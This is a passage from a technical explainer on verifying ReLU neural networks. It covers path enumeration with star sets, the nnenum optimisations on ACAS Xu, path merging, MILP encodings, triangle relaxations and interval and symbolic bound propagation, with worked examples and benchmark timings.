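Pruning helps most when the network has few inputs or when the analyst holds most of them constant. In an image classifier with more pixels than first-layer neurons, it may remove no paths until the second layer.

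### Computing the paths once and reusing them

The feasible paths depend on the network and the permitted inputs, but not on the property to be proved, so an engine can enumerate them once and check any number of properties against the stored list. Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (dynamic symbolic execution). Only about 1 percent of all activation patterns in their tests were feasible.

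Böing and colleagues' algorithm works through the network one layer at a time. It extends each path found so far by every pattern of the next layer and keeps the satisfiable combinations. Checking more often would find contradictions sooner, but the team found that one round of checks per layer best balanced running time and parallelism. The paths within a round are independent, so different processors can check them at the same time.

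The experiments used a network with 19 ReLUs to compare ways of enumerating the paths, and one with 38 ReLUs to compare the whole procedure with MathSAT and Z3, which decide whether logical formulas containing arithmetic have a solution. Each solver received the entire network as a single formula. The property being checked was a simple assertion about the outputs.

| Task | ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
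| Enumerate all paths, then check each | 19 | unfinished after 5 days |
| Enumerate layer by layer | 19 | 5 hours |
| Enumerate layer by layer, in parallel | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Enumerate layer by layer, in parallel | 38 | 15 hours |
| Check one property on the stored paths, in parallel | 38 | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
| Check the property on the whole network with MathSAT | 38 | 43 minutes |
| Check the property on the whole network with Z3 | 38 | 5.9 days |

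The smaller network has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 paths, so the naive method must have spent more than 0.8 seconds on each, which is very slow for a system of linear inequalities. Böing and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose solver, for these checks and describe their implementation as very unoptimized. For the larger network, the share of feasible patterns must have been far below 1 percent, because 1 percent of 2³⁸ is 2.7 billion paths, which no such solver could check in under six minutes on their server with 72 processors.

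For a single property, enumeration is much faster than Z3 but slower than MathSAT, because it takes 15 hours before the first check can begin. Each check then takes 5 minutes 25 seconds, compared with 43 minutes for MathSAT, which saves about 37.6 minutes per property. If later properties take as long as the first, enumeration makes up its initial 900 minutes after 900 / 37.6 ≈ 24 properties. This is elapsed time. In processor time, the break-even point would probably come much later, since the enumeration ran on many processors.

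A stored list is valid only for the inputs it covers. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) gives an example in which two properties share the same input range. Computing the exact output sets for the first property is slow because the range is large and contains many linear regions, but the second property can reuse them. A property with a smaller input range could also use the list, but the engine would have to add the new limits to every path condition.

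### Running the network on sets

Both properties in that example belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives unmanned aircraft turning advice. It is the most widely used test case for exact methods. Its designers first computed the advice as a 2-gigabyte lookup table, then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft and the two speeds, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Six layers of 50 ReLU neurons connect the inputs to the outputs, so the program has 2³⁰⁰ paths.

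The networks only approximate the table, so they need a separate safety check. Guy Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for this check. Property 3 requires the network to advise a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, verified the first four properties on all 45 networks by listing every feasible path. Their method, geometric path enumeration, passes a set of inputs through the network and splits the set wherever a neuron could be either on or off. It represents each set as a star set, which consists of a vector c, a matrix G and a list of linear inequalities P:

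S = { c + Gα : α satisfies P }.

At the start, c is zero, G is the identity matrix and P describes the permitted inputs, so α is simply the network's input. A star set is thus the state of one symbolic path under another name: c and G are the store, and P is the path condition. Three operations are enough to run a network:

- An affine layer with matrix A and bias vector b turns c into Ac + b and G into AG, and leaves P unchanged.
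- To find the largest or smallest value of a neuron's sum, the engine solves an LP over all α that satisfy P.
- To impose a condition d·x ≤ e on the current values x, the engine adds the inequality (dG)α ≤ e − d·c to P.

All three are exact. A plain list of inequalities on the current layer's values would describe the same set, but there is no known efficient way to apply a general affine function to such a list in many dimensions. A star set avoids this problem because its inequalities always constrain the original inputs.

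At each neuron, the engine checks which signs the sum can have within the star. If the sum is never negative, nothing changes. If it is never positive, the engine sets the neuron's row of G and its entry of c to zero. If both signs occur, the engine makes two copies of the star, adds the condition for "on" to one and the condition for "off" to the other, and sets the neuron to zero in the second.

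Take the small network with the inputs from the verification example, 2 ≤ a ≤ 8 and −½ ≤ b ≤ ½. In the first layer, x1 and x2 are always on and x3 and x4 always off, so there is no split. The sums in the second layer form the star

```
c = (−2, −6, −6)        G = | 2  0 |        P:  2 ≤ a ≤ 8
                            | 1  2 |            −½ ≤ b ≤ ½
                            | 0  0 |
```

The first sum, 2a − 2, ranges from 2 to 14, and the third sum is always −6. The second, a + 2b − 6, ranges from −5 to 3, so the engine splits the star at y2. One copy receives the inequality a + 2b ≥ 6 and keeps its matrix. The other receives a + 2b ≤ 6, and the engine sets the second row of its G and the second entry of its c to zero. These two stars are the two feasible paths of the verification example.

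This method already existed in a tool called NNV. *NNV* (2020) reports that on property 3 the exact star method was about 21 times as fast as Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, and 14 times as fast as its successor Marabou. Both solvers treat the network as one system of constraints. The star method reached a verdict on all 45 networks in a total of 1,371 seconds and found that three violate the property.

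An engine can also enumerate regions without a tree by starting in one region, finding which neurons' borders form its edges, and crossing each edge into the neighbouring region. In the small network, crossing the line a + 2b = 6 from the region around (3, 0) switches y2 on. The engine never tries an infeasible pattern, but it has to identify the redundant inequalities of every region and record which regions it has visited. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) applied such a traversal to ACAS Xu and solved a set of LPs in every region to check the property.

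### Making each path cheaper

Bak and colleagues looked for ways to spend less time on each path, rather than to reduce the number of paths. They measured every change on the 180 combinations of four properties and 45 networks, with a limit of ten minutes per instance on a laptop. In an accompanying talk, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) explains that the program initially spent most of its time on unnecessary copying, and after that on solving LPs. Most of the improvements therefore avoid solving LPs.

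**Depth-first search.** NNV explores the network layer by layer, much like breadth-first search, and completes a path only after advancing nearly all the others. Depth-first search follows one path to the end before starting the next, so it can find a violation early and stop. Depth-first search solved 34 more instances than breadth-first search, all of them violations of property 2. When a property holds, the engine has to visit every path either way, so the order makes little difference.

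To find the possible signs of a sum, the basic version made two copies of the star, added one sign condition to each, and checked each copy for feasibility with an LP. Computing the smallest and largest values of the sum directly also takes two LPs but avoids the copying. This halved the running time on many instances.

Storing a concrete point in every star is the same idea as Schlüter's witness. If the sum is positive at the stored point, the engine only has to compute the sum's minimum. If the minimum is zero or more, the neuron is always on. If it is negative, both signs occur, and the input that gave the minimum becomes the stored point of the new star. One LP per neuron is enough unless the sum at the stored point is exactly zero. This roughly halved the running time again.

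For many neurons, a rough check makes even one LP unnecessary. Next to each star, the engine keeps a zonotope, a set produced by applying an affine function to a box. It applies the same layers to the zonotope as to the star but ignores the inequalities that splits add, so the zonotope contains the whole star and possibly more. If a sum has only one sign on the zonotope, it has only that sign on the star. The engine finds the sum's extremes on the zonotope without an LP by separately setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest or smallest. For a + 2b − 6 in the example, the maximum is 8 + 1 − 6 = 3.

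**Bounds for a whole layer at once.** If a neuron has only one possible sign in a star, it has the same sign in every part of that star. The engine therefore finds the possible signs of all neurons in a layer as soon as it enters the layer. After a split, it rechecks only the neurons that could still have either sign. This requires extra LPs for those neurons but saves many for the others, and the net result was a slight gain.

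**Shrinking the box.** The zonotope does not take the splits into account, so it becomes less useful with each one. The engine therefore shrinks the underlying box after each split to the smallest box that still contains every point satisfying the new inequality. In the example, a + 2b ≥ 6 raises the lower limit for a from 2 to 5, since b is at most ½, and a + 2b ≤ 6 lowers the upper limit from 8 to 7. A more precise version takes all the inequalities into account by solving two LPs per input, but it was slower overall. On property 3 for network 3-2, it took 59 seconds, compared with 36 for the simple version and 40 without shrinking.

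Processors can work on different stars in parallel because the stars are independent. Each processor can keep its own list of unfinished stars and give some to another processor that runs out.

The cumulative effect of these changes, counted from the running times that Bak and colleagues list for every instance, was:

| Version | Instances solved, of 180 | Property 3, network 3-2 | Property 2, network 1-1 |
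|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | 578 s | over 600 s |
| Depth-first search | 124 | 537 s | over 600 s |
| + bounds instead of copies | 131 | 226 s | 404 s |
| + concrete point | 147 | 117 s | 159 s |
| + zonotope check | 147 | 53 s | 165 s |
| + whole layer at once | 152 | 40 s | 128 s |
| + simple shrinking of the box | 166 | 36 s | 46 s |
| + 12 threads | 180 | 8 s | 10 s |

Both properties hold for the networks in the last two columns, so the engine had to visit every path. The zonotope check cut the time by more than half for property 3, which covers a small range of inputs. It did not help with property 2, which covers a much larger range, until the engine also shrank the box.

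Bak and colleagues examined parallel execution more closely on property 2 for network 4-2, where every tool in an earlier comparison had run out of time or memory. A single thread listed the 484,555 feasible paths in 655 seconds, or about 1.4 milliseconds per path. A rented server with 48 processor cores did it in about 15 seconds. The time roughly halved with each doubling of the number of cores, until all the physical cores were in use.

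On property 9, NNV and the improved version both explored exactly 338,600 paths, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and the improved version 88, so the difference came from the time spent on each path. ERAN and Neurify, which work with approximations and refine them where necessary instead of listing paths, took 318 and 393 seconds. For networks with few inputs, going through several hundred thousand paths one by one can therefore be faster than trying to avoid them. Bak and colleagues concede that they may have tuned their method to ACAS Xu, though they consider its networks similar in size and number of inputs to others used for control.

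The optimizations became part of a tool called nnenum, short for "neural network enumeration". *nnenum* (2021) describes the next version, which first tries to prove a property with a fast approximation and splits neurons only if that fails. Combining the two made the tool slower at first, because the approximation's errors build up from layer to layer, so this version needed careful optimization as well. In 2020, six tools submitted results for ACAS Xu to the first VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verification. According to Bak's project page for the tool, *nnenum*, it was the only one to verify all the ACAS Xu instances, each in under 10 seconds. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that nnenum entered ten groups of benchmarks that year, with an additional method for computing bounds and the option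 of using a commercial LP solver.

### Where pruning stops helping

Discarding infeasible paths still leaves the feasible ones, whose number can grow exponentially, as it does in networks that fold their inputs. ACAS Xu is manageable because it has only five inputs and most of its properties cover a small part of their range. For property 7, which covers the entire range, the engine of Bak and colleagues went through hundreds of millions of paths in 5,948 seconds before it found a violation. They also tried image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, and succeeded only when the permitted change to the image was small enough. They consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks.

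Enumeration also follows every path to the end, even when a property is easy to prove. Property 1 is violated only if a certain output exceeds 1,500, but for one of the networks this output is always below 1. A rough estimate of the output range is therefore enough to prove the property. Neurify does this in 0.1 seconds, while enumeration takes 10 seconds.

The LPs become larger with depth, because every test that splits a path adds an inequality. In a balanced tree, Schlüter counts 2ᵏ⁻¹ LPs with k inequalities at level k, so about half of all LPs are at the last level and have the maximum number of inequalities. The number of unknowns stays the same, since it depends only on the number of inputs.

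Rounding is a problem mainly for very thin regions. LP solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept solutions that violate an inequality by a tiny amount. They may therefore report a region thinner than this tolerance as empty, or an empty region as feasible. Keeping an empty region only wastes time, but discarding a nonempty one can remove a path that contains a counterexample, which makes the method unsound. Because the network is continuous, its output in a very thin region is close to its output just outside, so this mostly matters for properties that hold by a narrow margin.

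A solver that always rounded towards the larger set would avoid this error. Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding, mainly because they knew of no fast LP solver that rounds this way. Rounding affects counterexamples too. While preparing their 2025 report, the VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They published one ranking that accepted only exact violations and another that allowed a small tolerance. The two rankings differed only in the order of the tools in fifth and sixth place.

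## Merging paths

Merging reduces the number of feasible paths by handling several of them as one. There are three ways to do this, with very different drawbacks. Paths that compute the same function from some point on can share the rest of the tree. An engine can also encode both outcomes of a branch in one formula and leave the choice between them to the solver. Or it can replace both outcomes with a single larger convex set, which removes the choice but adds behaviours that the network does not have. All three leave the network unchanged, whereas merging neurons changes it.

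### Sharing equal subtrees

If both children of a test compute the same function, the engine can delete the test and keep one child. Equal subtrees elsewhere in the tree can share one copy. In Schlüter and Nolte's tree for the small network, the four leaves that return 0 can be merged into one, which reduces the 13 leaves to 10. All 12 tests remain, because the sibling of each zero leaf computes a different function.

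Sharing would save more if the network had more layers, because the engine could run them once on the zero case instead of four times. The merged path would cover four regions, which an LP can handle here only because they form a rectangle. Most unions of regions are not convex, so no single system of linear inequalities describes them.

Schlüter considers equal subtrees very unlikely in practice when the outputs are real numbers, because almost all the inequalities and affine functions in the tree are different. The zeros in the small network are an exception, but all the neurons in a wide layer are less likely to be off at once. Equal subtrees are also hard to find. Decision diagrams for Boolean functions test their variables in a fixed order, so equal subtrees are easier to detect by comparing them symbol by symbol. Sorting the inequalities of a network's tree in this way would take a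 lot of computation.

Equal subtrees are more common when only the class label matters, because a few labels replace many affine functions. Schlüter's procedure starts with the tests whose children are both leaves. If the two labels agree, it replaces the test with a leaf, then moves up the tree. It visits each node once and solves no LPs. In Schlüter's preliminary tests, merging rarely went beyond the last few levels of the tree. It can still remove many nodes, since most nodes of a full binary tree are near the bottom.

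Suppose the small network assigns inputs to two classes, depending on whether its output is positive. On eight of the 13 leaves the output is never positive. Each of the other five needs one more test, which splits it in two and brings the total to 18 leaves. Schlüter's procedure removes only one of them, in the part of the plane below both lines, where the output is not positive whether y1 is on or off. If the engine tests y1 after y2 and y3 instead of before them, the procedure removes four leaves. Wherever y2 and y3 are off, the output is −y1, which is never positive, so both branches of a y1 test at the bottom of the tree have the same label.

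The order of operations can also change the number of paths before any merging. Max pooling keeps only the largest value of a small group. It can trade places with a ReLU because

max(ReLU(p), ReLU(q)) = ReLU(max(p, q)).

Where a convolutional network applies ReLU and max pooling in direct succession, an analyst can swap them by hand to reduce the number of branch patterns, because max(ReLU(a), ReLU(b)) = ReLU(max(a, b)). The left side has two ReLUs and one comparison, which makes eight patterns, three of them infeasible. The right side has one comparison and one ReLU, which makes four. For a group of k values, the swap reduces the number of patterns from 2²ᵏ⁻¹ to 2ᵏ, or from 128 to 16 for the common 2 × 2 group. The swap has no drawbacks, but opportunities are rare because a layer with learned weights usually separates a ReLU from the next maximum. Schlüter knows of no general method for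 finding such rearrangements automatically.

### Writing both branches into one formula

Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution*, give the example of a program that sets x to 0 if its input X is negative and to 5 otherwise. Instead of two copies of the execution, the engine can keep one in which

x = ite(X < 0, 0, 5).

The expression ite(c, p, q) means "p if c holds, otherwise q". The path condition becomes "X < 0 or X ≥ 0", which is always true and can be left out. For a ReLU with sum x, the merged value is ite(x > 0, x, 0). An engine that merges after every if-statement of a network has a single path and one large formula at the end. The formula is exact, so the method remains sound and complete, but the solver must now separate the cases.

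This can take longer than following the paths one by one. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that solvers have great difficulty with formulas full of alternatives. Merging also turns known values into symbolic ones, so the engine needs a solver for tests that it could otherwise evaluate directly. Their estimate of when merging pays uses four quantities:

- Q, the number of solver calls that each of the two copies would still make;
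- R, the number of these calls that would contain a new if-then-else term after merging;
- ζ, the cost of such a call compared with an ordinary one;
- A, the number of additional calls that merging makes necessary.

Keeping the copies separate costs 2Q, and merging them costs (Q − R) + ζR + A. Merging therefore pays if

(ζ − 1)R + A < Q.

In a fully connected network, every sum in the later layers depends on the merged neuron, so R is close to Q. A is close to zero because these sums would be symbolic even without merging. Merging a neuron therefore saves time if it makes the later calls take less than twice as long.

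Kuznetsov and colleagues added merging to KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, and tested it on the GNU Coreutils, a collection of 96 Unix command-line programs. They estimate that in one hour KLEE explored up to 11 orders of magnitude more paths with merging than without it. On 14 programs it explored fewer paths with merging. When they examined programs that had become slower, they found many solver calls that took longer because of if-then-else terms and disjunctions in the path condition.

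The program "sleep", which adds up numbers from the command line and then waits for that many seconds, gained from merging. Each additional number would otherwise multiply the number of paths, but merging leaves only one path after all the numbers. The sum is then a complicated expression, but only a few later tests use it. Merging is less favourable for a neural network because its later layers use every merged value.

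An engine can also merge paths in some parts of a program and follow them individually in others. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) describes MergePoint, a system that does this by summarising suitable stretches of code in one formula. MergePoint found twice as many bugs as earlier systems that follow individual paths, and explored orders of magnitude more paths.

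### A ReLU with a 0/1 variable

For ReLUs there is an encoding that needs no if-then-else terms. Let x be a neuron's sum and y its output, and suppose that x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding adds a variable z that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·z,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − z).

If z = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x this gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then requires x ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. If z = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x requires x ≤ 0. In each case the remaining inequality excludes nothing, because l and u are valid bounds. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the encoding is exact when the bounds are valid. An invalid bound makes the method unsound. For example, if u = 2 but the neuron's sum can reach 3, the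 encoding excludes all inputs with a sum above 2, and one of them may be a counterexample.

The whole network can be encoded as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this approach as a successor to encodings that list every ReLU's alternatives, and as a remedy for their excessive branching.

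In the earlier verification example, with 2 ≤ a ≤ 8 and −½ ≤ b ≤ ½, only y2 needs a 0/1 variable z, with l = −5 and u = 3. The solver maximises the output −(2a − 2) + 3·y2 and finds −2, which proves that the output never exceeds −2. The engine follows only one path, but the two values of z correspond to the two feasible paths in the earlier example. With n such variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a solver can rule out many of them together. However, *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that large networks remain difficult even for the best software. Much also depends on the choice of solver, as the gap between MathSAT and Z3 in the tests by Böing and colleagues showed.

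### Model checking the network's code

Bounded model checkers apply the one-formula approach to actual program code. They unroll every loop up to a fixed number of iterations, translate the result into a formula, and pass it to a solver. The limit on loops need not exclude any behavior of a feed-forward network, because its loops run a known number of times. The formula can also describe floating-point arithmetic exactly, including rounding, which the LP-based methods ignore.

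In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight verifiers for ordinary software on their benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs. About half of the programs violate the property to be checked, and the correct answers are known in advance, mostly by construction or exhaustive testing. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 percent.

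Two of the eight, ESBMC and CBMC, are bounded model checkers and solved the most programs:

| Programs | Number | ESBMC correct | CBMC correct | CBMC wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single mathematical and activation functions | 115 | 52 | 45 | 66 |
| Single layers with 2 to 10 values | 86 | 72 | 69 | 7 |
| Networks with limited sensitivity to their inputs | 108 | 16 | 55 | 0 |
| Networks built from logical formulas | 96 | 16 | 41 | 24 |
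| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 96 | 6 | 45 | 0 |
| Hopfield networks (recurrent) | 80 | 0 | 36 | 24 |
| Networks for control tasks | 296 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Networks that estimate probability densities | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ESBMC gave no wrong answers. CBMC reported a violation in 426 of its 492 verdicts, and 121 of these violations do not exist. Its figures are harder to interpret because a tool that reports violations this often will sometimes be right by chance.

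The networks built from logical formulas resemble those in the proof that verification is NP-complete. ESBMC solved all the networks built from five-variable formulas (15 to 40 ReLU neurons) and four of the twelve built from eight-variable formulas. Among the networks with limited sensitivity, it proved properties only for the narrowest, which have four neurons per layer. It found some violations in wider networks, where a single counterexample is enough to show that a property fails.

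Newer versions of ESBMC have not consistently done better. The 2024 version solved 162 programs, the 2025 version solved 231 with ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong answers.

These results do not isolate the difficulty that merging adds, since exact floating-point arithmetic makes every multiplication hard for the solver. They do show that a problem can be unmanageable even with a single path. Manino and colleagues note that specialised verifiers, which treat numbers as exact, can prove some properties of networks with more than a million neurons. The most effective of these verifiers rely on linear bounds and split cases only when necessary.

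### Replacing both branches with one convex set

The graph of a ReLU between l and u consists of two line segments, from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three points as corners. Two of its sides are given by y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The third is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l), so the remaining inequality is

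y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation has no 0/1 variables, so a network with any number of unstable neurons becomes a single linear program, with three inequalities for each unstable neuron.

Take the small network with 0.9 ≤ a ≤ 2.5 and −0.4 ≤ b ≤ 0.4. Only y1 is unstable, and its sum 2a − 2 ranges from l = −0.2 to u = 3. The upper side of the triangle is

y ≤ 3(x + 0.2)/3.2 = 0.9375x + 0.1875.

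The error is largest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to 0.1875. In general, the largest error is −lu/(u − l), so wider bounds make the relaxation worse. With l = −1 and u = 4, the largest error would be 0.8.

The MILP encoding also reduces to the triangle if z can be any number between 0 and 1. Some z then satisfies both y ≤ uz and y ≤ x − l(1 − z) exactly when y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). Solvers use this simplified problem, called a relaxation, to obtain bounds while they search for the right values of z. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares the encoding with a variant that replaces both −l and u with the larger of the two. The variant is exact for whole-number z, but its relaxation is looser. For l = −0.2 and u = 3, the looser relaxation allows y to reach 1.5 at x = 0, eight times the triangle's maximum there.

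Every true behaviour of the network lies inside the relaxation, so a property that holds for the relaxation also holds for the network. The method is therefore sound, but it is not complete. In the verification example, the triangle gives y2 ≤ ⅜(a + 2b − 1). The output is then at most

−(2a − 2) + (9/8)(a + 2b − 1),

which reaches 0.25 at a = 2, b = ½. The true output there is −2. The claim that the output never exceeds −2 is true, but the relaxation cannot prove it and produces a false counterexample instead.

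Errors from one layer carry over to the next. Suppose a layer has two neurons, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), followed by the subtraction p − q. The result is always x, so a chain of such layers returns its input unchanged. If x ranges from −1 to 1, both neurons are unstable, and the triangle relaxation of the first gives p ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the input 0, the relaxation allows p = ½ and q = 0, so the first layer can output ½. It then allows ¾ after the second layer and ⅞ after the third, although the true value is 0 after every layer.

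A tighter relaxation is based on a neuron's individual inputs instead of only their sum. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example ReLU(p + q − 1.5), with p and q between 0 and 1. At p = 1, q = 0, the triangle allows an output of 0.25, while the smallest convex set over both inputs allows only the true value, 0. The gap can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. In the verification example, this tighter set is exact at the four corners of the box and gives a maximum output of −2, which proves the claim without splitting into cases.

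However, the tighter sets require larger formulations. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that one such formulation gave no significant speed-up in its proposers' own experiments, and that the four-inequality encoding is still the most widely used. *Partition-based formulations* proposes intermediate versions that trade size against tightness.

### One star instead of many

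The exact star-set method splits a star at every neuron that could be either on or off. The approximate version keeps one star and adds a variable for the neuron's output, restricted by the triangle. In the verification example, the exact method ends with two stars after the second layer. The approximate method ends with one, in which the new variable v stands for the output of y2:

```
c = (−2, 0, 0)        G = | 2  0  0 |        P:  2 ≤ a ≤ 8,  −½ ≤ b ≤ ½
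                          | 0  0  1 |            v ≥ 0,  v ≥ a + 2b − 6
                          | 0  0  0 |            v ≤ ⅜(a + 2b − 1)
```

The number of stars stays at one no matter how many neurons are unstable. Each unstable neuron adds a variable and three inequalities, so the linear programs grow from layer to layer, in proportion to the number of unstable neurons so far.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) summarises measurements on the ACAS Xu networks. On average, the exact method was almost 19 times as fast as the early solver Reluplex, and the approximate method was about 118 times as fast. The approximate method was therefore roughly six times as fast as the exact one, on networks small enough for the exact method to finish.

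*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) extends star sets to images and compares the exact and approximate methods on VGG16 and VGG19, two large image classifiers. For a small permitted change to the image, both methods proved VGG16 robust in about a minute. In one test VGG19 was not robust, and the exact method returned a set of counterexamples. The approximate method could not determine whether VGG19 was robust, because the violations it found might have been outputs that the network never produces.

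Most of the running time in these tests went into the max-pooling and ReLU layers, where the method solves LPs. *NNV* avoids some of these LPs with a rough check of the bounds, much like the zonotope check. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a further version, the relaxed star, with a parameter that sets how many LPs the engine replaces with rougher approximations. At zero, the relaxed star is the same as the approximate star, and higher values make the analysis faster but the set larger.

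## Using bounds to find neurons that need no branch

A relaxation needs lower and upper bounds l and u on every neuron's sum, and an exact engine can use the same bounds to avoid branching. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on for every input considered, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. These neurons are called stable, and all others are unstable. A stable neuron cannot split a path, so a network with k unstable neurons has at most 2ᵏ paths over those inputs.

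The engine of Bak and colleagues checks the possible signs of each sum separately for every star. The methods below check them once for the whole input set, before following any path, which lets the engine simplify the network. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* that it can replace the ReLU of an always-on neuron with the identity function and delete an always-off neuron. If every neuron in a layer is stable, the layer is affine and the engine can merge it with the next one by multiplying their matrices.

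### Propagating intervals

The simplest way to obtain bounds is interval propagation, which computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. To find the lower bound of a neuron's weighted sum, the engine multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its incoming range and each negative weight by the upper end, then adds up the products and the bias. For the upper bound, it swaps the two ends. The ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Interval propagation takes little more work than running the network on a few inputs.

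For the small network with 2.2 ≤ a ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1.2, the result is:

| Neuron | Range of the sum | State | Range after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.2 to 5.4 | on | 2.2 to 5.4 |
| x2 | −0.2 to 3 | unstable | 0 to 3 |
| x3 | −5.4 to −2.2 | off | 0 |
| x4 | −3 to 0.2 | unstable | 0 to 0.2 |
| y1 | 0.2 to 6.6 | on | 0.2 to 6.6 |
| y2 | −3.8 to −0.6 | off | 0 |
| y3 | −6 to −5.8 | off | 0 |

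Two of the seven neurons are unstable, which leaves 4 candidate paths instead of 128. Only two of the four are feasible away from the line a = 2b, because the sums for x2 and x4 are negatives of each other. The intervals don't capture this relation, and tightening them is impossible because −0.2 to 3 and −3 to 0.2 are already the exact ranges. To discard the other two paths, the engine still has to check feasibility for both neurons together.

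When 2 ≤ a ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.5, no neuron is unstable and only one path remains. On that path the network computes −2a + 2, so the output lies between −4 and −2. Interval propagation alone would give the wider range of −5 to −1, but its bounds are tight enough to identify the path, and the path's formula gives the exact range.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one set of intervals contains another, every neuron that is unstable under the narrower intervals is also unstable under the wider ones. The method therefore stays sound when bounds are too wide, because loose bounds can add unnecessary branches but never remove a necessary one. The engine can also handle rounding simply by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

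### Why intervals become too wide

Interval propagation treats the inputs of a neuron as if they could vary independently. Suppose one layer computes p + q and p − q from two values p and q, the next layer does the same with the results, and the biases keep all the neurons on. Apart from constants, the second layer returns 2p and 2q. If p and q each have a range of width 1, the true ranges of these outputs have width 2. The computed intervals have width 2 after the first layer but 4 after the second, because the calculation ignores that p + q and p − q depend on the same two values. If later layers repeat this pattern, the overestimate doubles every two layers, so after 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

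*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* found the same exponential growth in trained networks. Wider intervals are more likely to include zero, so the engine may classify stable neurons as unstable. This happens in the small network with 1.4 ≤ a ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.5. The lower bounds for x1 and x2 are 1.4 and 0.4, so the lower bound for y1 is 1.4 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.2. But x1 is smallest at b = 0 and x2 at b = 0.5, so no input reaches both minima. The sum for y1 is actually 2a − 2, which is at least 0.8.

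### Carrying formulas instead of numbers

ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, avoids this error with symbolic intervals. For each neuron, it stores a lower and an upper affine function of the network's inputs, and computes numeric bounds from them only to check the neuron's sign. In the last example, the formulas a + 2b for x1 and a − 2b for x2 add up to 2a, so the engine finds that y1 is always on.

An unstable neuron has no single affine formula. ReluVal replaces its output with the constants 0 and u, which discards all information about how the output depends on the inputs. Its successor, Neurify, keeps some of this information. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe how it bounds the ReLU by two sloping lines instead of two constants. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle relaxation, with slope u/(u − l). If s is the sum,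 the lower line can be any line

ReLU(s) ≥ αs, with α between 0 and 1,

as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) states the general rule. The line is valid because αs is at most s when s is positive and at most 0 when s is negative. Neurify uses α = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel.

Take the box 1.8 ≤ a ≤ 3, 0 ≤ b ≤ 1.2. The neurons x2 and x4 are unstable, with sums from −0.6 to 3 and from −3 to 0.6. Their upper lines are

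x2 ≤ ⅚(a − 2b) + ½  and  x4 ≤ −⅙(a − 2b) + ½.

The sum for y1 is x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2, where x1 = a + 2b and x3 = 0. Inserting the upper lines gives

sum for y1 ≤ (a + 2b) + ⅔(a − 2b) + 1 − 2 = (5/3)a + ⅔b − 1.

This is largest at a = 3, b = 1.2, where it equals 4.8. For the lower bound the engine inserts the lower lines with slopes α₂ for x2 and α₄ for x4:

sum for y1 ≥ (a + 2b) + (α₂ − α₄)(a − 2b) − 2.

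Neurify's slopes are ⅚ and ⅙, so the right side becomes (5/3)a + ⅔b − 2, which is at least 1 on the box. The neuron is therefore always on, which neither intervals nor ReluVal can establish:

| Method | Bounds on the sum for y1 |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 to 7 |
| ReluVal | −0.2 to 7 |
| Neurify | 1 to 4.8 |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | 1.6 to 4.8 |
| True range | 1.6 to 4 |

Wang and colleagues found that the sloping lines removed, on average, 59.64 percent more of the overestimation than symbolic intervals did. Neurify was on average 20 times as fast as ReluVal, though part of this speedup came from a better way of splitting cases.

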